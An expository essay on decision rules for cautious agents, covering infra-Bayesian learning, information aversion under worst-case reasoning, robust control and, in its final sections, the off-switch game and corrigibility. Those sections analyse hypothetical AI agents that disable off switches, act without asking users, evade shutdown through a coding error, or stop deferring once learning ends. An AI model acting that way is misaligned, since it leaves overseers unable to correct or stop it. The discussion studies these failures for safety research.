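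Even when the sum is infinite, the search may take too long. In the first case, 99 attempts reduce the chance of failure to 1%. If *D*(*t*) falls only slightly faster, roughly as 1/(*t* log *t*), the number of attempts needed grows exponentially as the agent demands more certainty.

The condition is about discovering actions and doesn't address whether the agent survives them. Halpern and his colleagues' algorithm extends an earlier method that assumes an untried action gives the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise. This assumption helps the agent find missed opportunities efficiently, but it is dangerous if a newly discovered action could be a trap.

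### Learning a partial description

Some theorists try to avoid the need for a true model through agnostic learning, in which the agent assumes nothing about the world and aims only to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this is hard for agents that act. In the simplest such problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, and reinforcement learning usually requires more data than is practical.

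Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced another approach, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. It assigns each action a credal set, which contains every distribution that agrees with the description. The agent learns which description holds and uses maxmin expected utility for everything the description leaves open.

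*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example with traffic lights. Residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses the same third road at its own set of lights. The total number of leisure trips has a fixed average, and so does the traffic on the third road. The agent doesn't try to model the split between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

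Suppose the residents make 600 trips a day and 300 cars use the third road. Each set of lights has a 60-second cycle, and no light is shorter than 10 seconds. If a light is red for *R* seconds of each cycle, drivers wait *R*²/120 seconds on average.

| Setting | Total wait if everyone goes to the beach | Total wait if everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Best for a beach day | 104 minutes | 279 minutes |
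| Equal red and green everywhere | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |

The agent chooses the equal setting because it has the shortest worst-case wait. The agent can still learn how much traffic the third road carries. If it turned out to carry 600 cars, the best guarantee would come from giving the residents 40 seconds of red instead of 30. A Bayesian who assumed a constant split might observe traffic during a month of beach weather, set the lights for beach traffic, and cause long queues on the first rainy day.

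Kosoy's standard for success is the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true partial hypothesis *h*\* but not what the world will do within its limits. Kosoy and Pathak write the regret after *T* rounds as

*R*<sub>*T*</sub> = *T* · max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*P*∈*h*\*(*x*)</sub> E<sub>*P*</sub>[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (expected total reward),

where *x* is an action, *y* its outcome and *r* the reward. In the traffic example, the first term stands for a wait of 150 minutes every day.

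This benchmark is less conservative than it looks, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that an agent with low regret achieves about what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the residents always go to the beach, and "always to the beach" is one of the agent's hypotheses, such an agent will approach 104 minutes.

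### Regret bounds and how the agent learns

Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds for a broad class of hypotheses with a linear structure, including those in the traffic example. The following year, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes, with a finite number of states and actions. Their bound also grows roughly as √*T*, where *T* is the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Neither result showed that the algorithm could run in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can, again with regret of about √*T*.

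A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, shows how an agent can learn a partial description. The agent keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible for each action. The set starts small and only grows. The agent picks the action with the best worst case over this set and repeats it for a block of *n* rounds. If the average outcome falls inside the set, the agent has earned at least the benchmark, minus about 1/√*n* per round for noise. If the average falls outside, the agent may have lost a lot in that block, but it enlarges the set to include that average.

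Each enlargement increases the volume of the set by a constant factor, so only about log *n* can happen. The total regret is therefore about *n* log *n* from the surprising blocks plus *T*/√*n* from the others. Over a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000. The faster algorithm moves on as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with its set, without waiting for the block to end.

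The agent doesn't have to learn everything. If only some of what the true hypothesis allows ever happens, the agent can't discover the rest, but it loses nothing by not knowing it.

### What infra-Bayesianism leaves open

The most basic objection is that infra-Bayesianism still requires the class to contain a true hypothesis, as Kosoy and Pathak state, although that hypothesis may be partial. If the residents' total number of trips doubled one summer, every description in the traffic agent's class could be false, and the bound would no longer apply. Allowing partial hypotheses is real progress, because a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. But for the third kind of device, somebody would still need to think of a hypothesis loose enough to cover it, such as "at most one passed device in ten does harm, for whatever reason".

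Kosoy acknowledges a second limitation, that the agent has to accept a weaker notion of regret. This regret compares the agent's reward with the best reward it could have guaranteed, rather than the best it could have obtained in the world it actually faced. An agent may therefore satisfy the regret bound while missing a large opportunity that none of its true hypotheses describes.

Computation is a more practical obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If they form a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Several other small generalisations also make the problem NP-hard. In one case, learning is hard even though finding the best action for a known hypothesis is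 easy.

There has been little experimental work so far. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two actions. One action gave a reward of 1 with 70% probability, and the other gave the same reward with 30% probability. In risky worlds, the action with the 70% chance also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best under their current beliefs.

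| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior in the risky worlds, and far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. In the mostly safe worlds, it missed nearly all of the extra reward available. These results support worst-case reasoning when the prior may be badly wrong. But both agents' model sets included the risky world, so the experiments don't test what happens when the truth is outside those sets. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the state never changes, and that its regret still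 grows in proportion to time.

The largest safety gap concerns traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. The learning algorithm described above starts with a small set of possible outcomes, so at first it rules out bad outcomes it hasn't yet seen, and it learns about them only when they happen. The proofs still hold because a bad round in a bandit problem has no lasting effect, and in the version with episodes the agent gets a fresh start each time. In a world with traps, the agent would need another protection against those it hasn't yet seen, such as the mentor in Kosoy's earlier work, who never enters a trap.

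## Whether a worst-case reasoner wants information

An agent might assume the worst about traps it hasn't found and also look for evidence about where they are. Theorists disagree about whether one agent can consistently do both, because a worst-case reasoner may have no use for evidence. In the device example, the worst-case rule rejected even a harmless, perfect test.

### The device under three rules

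The worst-case rule rejects the test because it ignores probabilities. Maxmin expected utility, which ranks each option by its lowest average over a credal set, accepts it. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of harm is between 1% and 20%. Both options do worst at 20%, where using the device untested is worth 10 − 110 × 0.2 = −12 and testing it first is worth 9 − 10 × 0.2 = 7.

Savage proposed another robust rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An act's regret is how far it falls short of the best act given the device's true nature. If the device is benign, using it untested is best, so leaving it alone has a regret of 10 and testing has a regret of 1. If the device is harmful, leaving it alone is best, so using it untested has a regret of 100 and testing still has a regret of 1. The agent picks the act with the smallest maximum regret.

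| Rule | Use it untested | Leave it alone | Test first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | −100 | 0 | −1 | Leave it alone |
| Lowest expected value, with a 1% to 20% chance of harm | −12 | 0 | 7 | Test first |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 100 | 10 | 1 | Test first |

Whether a robust agent investigates therefore depends on which rule it follows. The agent with the credal set would give up as much as 8 for the test, while an agent sure that the chance of harm is 5% would give up at most 5. In this case, doubt about the probability makes information more valuable. The robust agent would refuse to give up the usual 1 for the test only if it thought the chance of harm might be above 90%.

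Minimax regret also has problems. It ignores probabilities as completely as the worst-case rule does, so an agent that follows it would give up almost 10 for the test even if the chance of harm were one in a million. The agent's choice can also depend on options it rejects. Suppose we add a fourth option, a bet that loses 15 if the device is benign and wins 20 if it is harmful. The largest regrets are now 120 for using the device, 20 for leaving it alone, 21 for testing and 25 for the bet. The agent rejects the bet, but adding it changes the agent's choice from testing to leaving the device alone.

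Both rules also reject a dangerous test. If the test sets off the harm in half of all harmful devices, its lowest expected value is −3 and its largest expected regret is 51, so leaving the device alone is better under either rule. Asking a mentor, which reduces the reward by 2, has a lowest expected value of 6 and a largest regret of 2, so the agent would ask under either rule.

### How learning can widen a credal set

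The test in the table is perfect, so its result means the same thing whatever the chance of harm. When evidence is harder to interpret, an agent with a credal set can become less certain after seeing it.

Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin out of sight, and *Y* is an unrelated event about which the agent knows nothing, with a probability *y* anywhere from 0 to 1. An informant offers to tell the agent whether the two match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and *Y* happened, or it landed tails and *Y* didn't. The probability of a match is ½*y* + ½(1 − *y*) = ½, whatever *y* is. If the informant reports a match, Bayes' rule gives

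P(heads | match) = ½*y* / ½ = *y*.

If the informant reports a mismatch, the probability of heads is 1 − *y*. Before the report, the agent was sure that the probability of heads was one half. After either report, it knows only that the probability is between 0 and 1, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Now suppose the agent can bet on the coin, winning 12 on heads and losing 10 on tails. Before the report, the bet's expected value is ½ × 12 − ½ × 10 = 1, so the agent accepts it. After either report, its lowest expected value is −10, so the agent refuses the bet and gets 0. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the report.

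This contradicts the spirit of Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, but the theorem still holds for each separate value of *y*. An agent sure that *y* is 0.9 would bet after a match and decline after a mismatch, raising its expected value from 1 to 4.9. An agent sure that *y* is 0.1 would do the opposite and gain as much. The agent with the whole range can't use the report because it doesn't know whether a match is a reason to bet or to decline. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information that is relevant to its prediction.

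Something similar can happen with a test of uncertain quality. Suppose the agent knows that 5% of devices are harmful and is offered a free, harmless test. The test gives the right result with probability *a*, whether or not the device is harmful, but the agent knows only a lower limit for *a*. On average, using the device untested is worth 4.5, and using it only if it passes is worth 14.5*a* − 5. The guaranteed value of the second option therefore depends on the lower limit.

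| Lowest possible accuracy | If the device passes | If the device fails | Guaranteed average with the test | Does the agent want the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | 0 | No |
| 50% | Uses it | Leaves it alone | 2.25 | No |
| 60% | Uses it | Leaves it alone | 3.7 | No |
| 70% | Uses it | Leaves it alone | 5.15 | Yes |
| 90% | Uses it | Leaves it alone | 8.05 | Yes |

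The agent wants the test if it knows that the accuracy is at least about 66%. If the accuracy could be lower, the agent avoids the test because its worst case changes when a device fails. Before testing, the worst case is that the test is poor and will reject many good devices. After a device fails, the worst case is that the test is perfect and the device is certainly harmful.

Avoiding the test also makes the agent more dangerous. With a lower limit of 50%, it would use a harmful device at most 2.5% of the time if it took the test, but it prefers to use the device untested, with a 5% chance of harm. A worst-case rule can therefore make an agent less cautious by making it avoid evidence.

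### Committing to a plan

The aversion disappears if the agent can choose a complete plan before it looks and then stick to it. In the coin example, it has four simple plans. Always betting is worth 1 and never betting is worth 0. Betting only after a match is worth 11*y* − 5, which could be as low as −5, and betting only after a mismatch could be just as bad. The agent therefore chooses to always bet, and hearing the informant's report does it no harm.

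This works for free information in general because the agent can always choose a plan that ignores the result, as in the proof of Good's theorem. But Good's agent doesn't need to commit to a plan, because it updates by Bayes' rule and so will carry out the best plan anyway.

An agent that commits to a plan in advance may later have to do things that look terrible at the time. After the informant's report, it must accept a bet that could be worth −10. When the test may be only 50% accurate, the best advance plan is to use the device whatever the result. The agent would then use a device that had just failed a test, even though it estimates that the chance of harm could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Few designers would want this from an agent that is supposed to avoid irreparable harm.

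Commitment can also make an agent's choice depend on a payment it can no longer recover. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows this with a version of Ellsberg's urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can first pay 3 for a bet that wins 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent can bet on black or red and wins 10 if it picks the right colour.

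If the agent has paid, its best plan is to bet on red. It then wins on any of the 80 balls that aren't black, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 whatever the mixture. If it hasn't paid, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33. So after learning that the ball isn't yellow, a committed agent bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't. The evidence and the available bets are the same in both cases, so its choice depends on whether it paid the 3, a sunk cost that economics students learn to ignore.

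### Does this discredit worst-case rules?

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), a revised version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, set off a debate in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. They borrow their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, the founders of the maxmin rule. A choice is rational if the person who made it wouldn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained, without learning any new facts. By this standard, they argue, people who defend Ellsberg's choices as rational should be embarrassed by where those choices lead.

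An agent that neither commits to a plan nor foresees that it will change its mind does even worse. It may pay a small fee for a plan that wins on red or yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to black, because the chance of black is now at least one third and the chance of red could be 0. It has then paid the fee for a bet on black or yellow, which it could have had for free.

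An agent that foresees the switch will avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined this kind of aversion to free evidence in 2008. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites them for the point that agents with imprecise probabilities don't always value learning.

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who wrote a reply to the critique, has defended agents that plan around their own future choices. In his work, avoiding information is one side of a trade-off between learning and commitment. The agent avoids facts only because it will respond to them in a way it now considers harmful, much as someone trying to quit smoking throws the cigarettes away.

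Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject that comparison. A smoker's craving has a physical cause that reasoning can't remove, and a player in a game makes a commitment in order to influence an opponent. The agent that avoids information is guarding only against its own way of representing uncertainty, which it could change. Their reply seems fair for a person who can stop and reflect. A controller in flight can't revise its decision rule, but its designer could have done so beforehand, so the objection applies to the designer instead.

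Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff to change the rule by dropping any probabilities in the credal set that would make the agent abandon its original plan. In the urn, an agent that has paid the 3 would drop every mixture in which fewer than 20 balls are red, and an agent that hasn't would keep them all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the two agents then hold different beliefs about the same ball on the same evidence.

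Epstein and Schneider instead proposed using only rectangular sets. As in robust Markov decision processes, a rectangular set lets the agent combine any possible probability for the result with any possible probabilities after it. The agent's plan and its later choices then agree, and it has no reason to avoid free information. But making a set rectangular can make the agent much more pessimistic. In the coin example, the agent would have to allow for a 100% chance of tails both after a match and after a mismatch. It would then refuse the bet from the start, as if it no longer knew that the coin was fair.

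With the test that may be only 50% accurate, the rectangular set allows a chance of harm before the test as high as 52.5%, although the agent knows that only 5% of devices are harmful. Using the device untested now has a lowest expected value of −47.75, while testing first still guarantees 2.25, so the agent takes the test. For safety, this may be the most attractive of the remedies, because it errs towards caution and investigation. However, the agent has to know what evidence it will receive before it can build the set, and a set that is rectangular for one test may not be for another.

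Nehring accepts part of the criticism but defends robustness as an aim. He argues that robust choice inherently depends on context, so it can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. The bet that changed the regret-minimising agent's choice is an example of such a violation. It is hard to judge whether such violations are acceptable. A designer may tolerate them if the menu of options is stable, but they are a weakness if somebody can steer the agent by adding options.

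Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even an expected-utility agent may be rationally required to reject free and relevant evidence if it is unsure whether it will update by Bayes' rule. So the critique gives reason to check how an agent will respond to what it learns, and to prefer tests whose reliability the agent knows. It doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is incompatible with investigation, since the maxmin agent valued the perfect test.

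Al-Najjar and Weinstein also note that avoiding bets with unknown odds is reasonable when an opponent can adjust the odds after seeing which bet somebody has chosen. They think people carry this habit over to urns that nobody is manipulating. By that argument, worst-case rules suit an agent that defends a computer network against attackers better than one that studies a river's flood risk.

### A policymaker who doubts the models

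Economists have also used more realistic problems to study whether robust agents would experiment. *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) begins with a policymaker who isn't robust. The policymaker has two models of inflation and unemployment, both calibrated to American data up to the early 1960s. One model lets the policymaker reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, and the other doesn't. The policymaker starts with a probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule, so changing policy to see what happens can be worthwhile.

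To measure the value of deliberate experiments, they solved two Bellman equations, one for a policymaker who experiments and learns and one for a policymaker who learns only from whatever data come along. The benefits of deliberate experiments were small, much like those of deliberate exploration in the drone and racing simulations.

Hansen then joined the three for *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008), in which the policymaker fears that each of the two models is slightly wrong and, separately, that the probabilities assigned to them are wrong. They computed policies robust to these errors and compared them with the earlier policies, which took the models and probabilities as correct. Bayes' rule still gives the policymaker a reason to experiment, but the two fears change policy in different ways.

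The device example gives a simple reason why they might. In that example, fear about the prior is doubt about how many devices are harmful, while fear about the models is doubt about how each kind of device will behave, including how it will respond to the test.

| What the agent doubts | Most it would give up for the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 5% of devices are harmful and the test is perfect | 5 |
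| The share of harmful devices, which could be 1% to 20% | 8 |
| The accuracy of the test, which could be 90% to 100% | 3.55 |
| Both | 5.2 |

Here, doubt about the prior makes the test more valuable because the agent would no longer use the device untested, while doubt about the test makes its result less useful. Neither effect always holds. If the agent thought that up to 60% of devices might be harmful, it would give up at most 4 for the test, because it would expect to use so few devices even after testing. The effects could also run in different directions in monetary policy. But a designer who wants a "more robust" agent needs to decide which part of the model the agent should doubt, since that choice can change how much it investigates.

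An agent's fear of model error can also respond to evidence. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models an agent that has a prior over several models but fears that the true one is missing. In an earlier version of the paper, this fear fades if a model explains past observations well. In the long run, the agent may behave like an expected-utility maximiser, a robust controller or a pure worst-case reasoner, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models. It may also keep switching between bold and cautious behaviour, which Lanzani applies to cycles in monetary policy. Such an agent might value data partly because a good fit would reduce its fear, although a long run of good fits could leave it unprepared for a rare disaster.

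### Risk-sensitive dual control

Control engineers have combined the two approaches more directly. A dual controller normally minimises the average total cost. A risk-sensitive one minimises

E[exp(κ × total cost)],

where κ is a positive number that sets how strongly the controller fears large costs. As κ approaches 0, the controller behaves like an ordinary one. The exponential is the same as in Hansen and Sargent's formula for an agent with an imaginary opponent, with κ as the inverse of the price of distortion.

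Dey and Moore (1997), in *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*, derived a Bellman equation for this problem. In the notation used for Feldbaum's controller, it is

*V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*I*) = min<sub>*u*</sub> E[ exp(κ · *c*(*x*, *u*)) · *V*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*I*′) | *I*, *u* ].

The immediate and later costs are now multiplied instead of added. The input *u* still affects both, because it changes the information *I*′ the controller will have later. So probing can still help a controller designed to avoid large costs. Dey and Moore note that the optimum is as hard to compute as in ordinary dual control.

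Worst-case reasoning also limits the probes the controller can use. In the earlier system, the gain had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and caution alone gave an input of 0.8. The table shows how κ changes this.

| κ | Best input for a single period | Inputs with an infinite expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | Only extremely large ones |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.73 and above |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 and above |
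| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.58 and above |
| 2 | None | All |

The expected cost can be infinite because the bell curve allows extreme values of the gain, and a strong input multiplies them. When ten later periods could use the information, the best first input for an ordinary dual controller was about 1.15. At a κ of 1, that input has an infinite expected cost, so the controller rejects it however much it could learn, although a smaller probe is still possible. At a κ of 2, every input has an infinite expected cost, so the controller has no basis for choosing, much like the operator who expected the machine to break whatever happened.

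To get a controller they could compute, Dey and Moore looked only one period ahead and added a term that adjusts the penalty for uncertainty about the gain. In the version without worst-case reasoning, their setting halves the ordinary penalty, which would give an input of 0.89 in the example above. This is a weak form of probing, because the input stays between the cautious and certainty-equivalent values.

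The two controllers were tested on a simulated system with a drifting gain, over 1,000 time steps. In one test, the shocks to the gain were correlated over time, although both controllers were designed for independent shocks. In the other, the shocks had a variance of 4, although both controllers were designed for a variance of 1. The risk-sensitive controller had a lower cost in both tests.

These results support robustness to the wrong kind of noise, but Dey and Moore report only the two cases. Their stated measure of performance is the average squared output, although the target was 1, and that measure favours a controller that holds back. They also used a κ ten times larger in the second test than in the first, and had no general rule for choosing it.

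## Whether uncertainty about human wishes keeps an agent safe

A dual controller may be uncertain about how a system works, but its objective is fully specified. An agent that works for people may also be uncertain about what they want. Some AI researchers think this uncertainty makes the agent safer, because if it might be wrong about people's wishes, it has a reason to let them stop it.

### The off-switch game

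A robot with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much she would value a particular action. The robot can act without asking her, switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it proposes the action and waits for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

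Neth illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

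In general, let *U* be the utility of the action and π(*U*) the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, and so approves exactly when *U* is at least 0, this incentive is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either above or below 0. As they point out, the reasoning is the same as for the value of free information, because her decision reveals whether the action is good or bad for her.

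The argument works only if Alice's decision about whether to switch the robot off depends on *U*. Lightning might also switch the robot off, but its chance of striking doesn't depend on *U*. Waiting to see whether it strikes is never better than the best immediate choice, so the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Alice.

The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table shows this for three ranges of possible utility. Its last column gives the rate of wrong answers at which asking stops being worthwhile.

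| Range of possible utility | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

### When people give wrong answers

The error rates in the table come from one of Neth's two objections to the off-switch game. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the booking is worth to her. With a range of −10 to 90, asking is worth

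0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. For a range from −*L* to *M*, the limit is *L*²/(*L*² + *M*²), so even a tiny error rate can stop a sufficiently confident agent from deferring.

Letting Rob hear the answer before it decides doesn't help much. With an error rate of 2%, a refusal means an 84% chance that Alice really doesn't want the hotel. Rob still books it, because Alice would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it. Good's theorem still holds, but it gives Rob a reason only to listen to Alice, not to obey her.

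In Neth's example, people are as likely to be wrong about important choices as about trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for mistakes, but they assume that people make them mostly when little is at stake. The chance of approval in their model is

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With the range of −10 to 90, asking Alice remains worthwhile until β reaches about 6.6, at which point she answers wrongly about 8% of the time. That is more than six times the error rate Rob could tolerate in Neth's version. So the argument for deferring depends heavily on which questions people get wrong. It is weakest for plans that are too complicated for a person to judge, where a serious mistake is as likely as a trivial one.

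If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

In the first term, π′ measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the value of the action. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if she did so at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is sure where it should go, and the toddler's button presses contain little information, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

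Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, because it gets worse at picking an action to propose. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Rob can reasonably ignore Alice if its prior is sensible. But Neth points out that people turned to uncertain agents because specifying a reward function correctly is so hard, and specifying a prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. In one of his examples, Rob is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

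Neth's other objection is that the agent may not value learning at all. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it might mislead. Dilation can have the same effect, and so can the agent's doubt about whether it will update by Bayes' rule. Such doubt is reasonable, because exact updating is NP-hard in general and a real agent can at best approximate it. This objection seems less serious in practice, since a small risk of updating badly will rarely outweigh a large benefit from asking, but it counts against claims that such agents are provably safe.

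### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

So far Alice has known everything relevant about the hotel. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has private information. It assumes that the person is rational, that asking carries no penalty, and that both sides want the same outcome.

In the main example, an assistant helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

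| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. On average, running the code is worth −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average result rises to 1.75, the highest possible. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both sides are rational and want the same thing.

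The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it knows. In the example, a user who knew the type of code would approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of 2. If instead the user can tell the assistant everything she knows, the assistant never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems. One type of code is worth +1 on version 1.0, −2 on version 1.1 and +3 on version 2.0. The other is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both types, which gives an average value of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best plan gives 1.33, but the assistant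 now runs the first type without asking.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the assistant one extra message changes the best plan from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. More information or communication never lowers the best possible average payoff, but it can allow new plans, some of which require the assistant to bypass the user. This may be harmless if the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that payoffs often can't represent all of a person's preferences, so she may still want to stop a plan that maximises them.

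### When nothing is left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources instead and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, raised the related problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can, even if it is still uncertain.

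Suppose Rob has watched Alice for years and knows that she refuses every expensive hotel. Rob thinks she does this out of habit, whether or not she would enjoy the stay, so it learns nothing about the booking's value from her refusal. It still believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90. But asking is now worth 0, because she is certain to refuse, while booking is worth 40 on average, so Rob books without asking.

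Michael Cohen argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023) that researchers should therefore speak of expected information gain, not uncertainty. An agent that doesn't expect any observation to change its beliefs will act as if its utility function were the average of those it considers plausible. If it expects to learn more, it has a reason to be careful in the meantime. Cohen suggests applying the measure that guides Inq's exploration to the agent's beliefs about the utility function.

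Cohen adds that, unfortunately, this expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah replied that the theorem Cohen cites applies only in the limit and doesn't give a speed. Cohen conceded this but said he believed the total expected gain over all time is finite, so the gain at each step must shrink faster than 1/*t*. A finite total doesn't imply that, because the gain could be tiny for a long time and then briefly jump, but it does mean the agent's incentive to defer can't stay above any fixed positive level forever.

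Shah doesn't find fully updated deference very worrying in itself. If the agent's prior includes people's true utility function and the agent interprets their behaviour correctly, he thinks it can maximise expected utility without this being a problem, even though it would then prevent people from shutting it down. Cohen agrees that such an agent could be safe, but only if it understands people's wishes well by the time it stops learning. He suggests that it might need enough information to identify the best policy. Shah considers this too strict, because a household robot can be useful without finding the perfect cleaning schedule.

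Their disagreement therefore comes down to whether the learning stops because the agent knows enough or because people's behaviour can't settle the question. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes such a limit on what an agent can infer from watching people. Suppose Alice orders coffee. If she wanted coffee, that was her only good choice, but if she wanted any hot drink, tea would have been just as good. An observer who starts with even odds should now be two thirds sure that she wanted coffee. That order can't make the observer any more certain, even if Alice always picks one of her best options. And if two goals recommend the same choices in every situation the agent can watch, it will never learn which one she has.

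### Errors in the agent's picture of human wishes

Shah raises two other objections that he takes more seriously. It is hard to write a prior that is guaranteed to include the true utility function, and any rule for inferring wishes from behaviour is an assumption that may be wrong. He cites a result by Ryan Carey for the first objection.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an AI system that learns a person's wishes from her instructions but may contain a programming error. Its safe action is worth 1. Its risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty system chooses the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so her instructions can't change its choice. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ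 is 1, which gives a result of −50. These cases alone reduce the average by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add to it.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. Carey therefore tried several designs that force it to obey.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to shut down | The faulty system carries on |
| Always obeys a shutdown command | The faulty system shuts down, and the average result can reach 0.9 |
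| Always obeys, but can avoid the situation where the command works | The faulty system avoids that situation |
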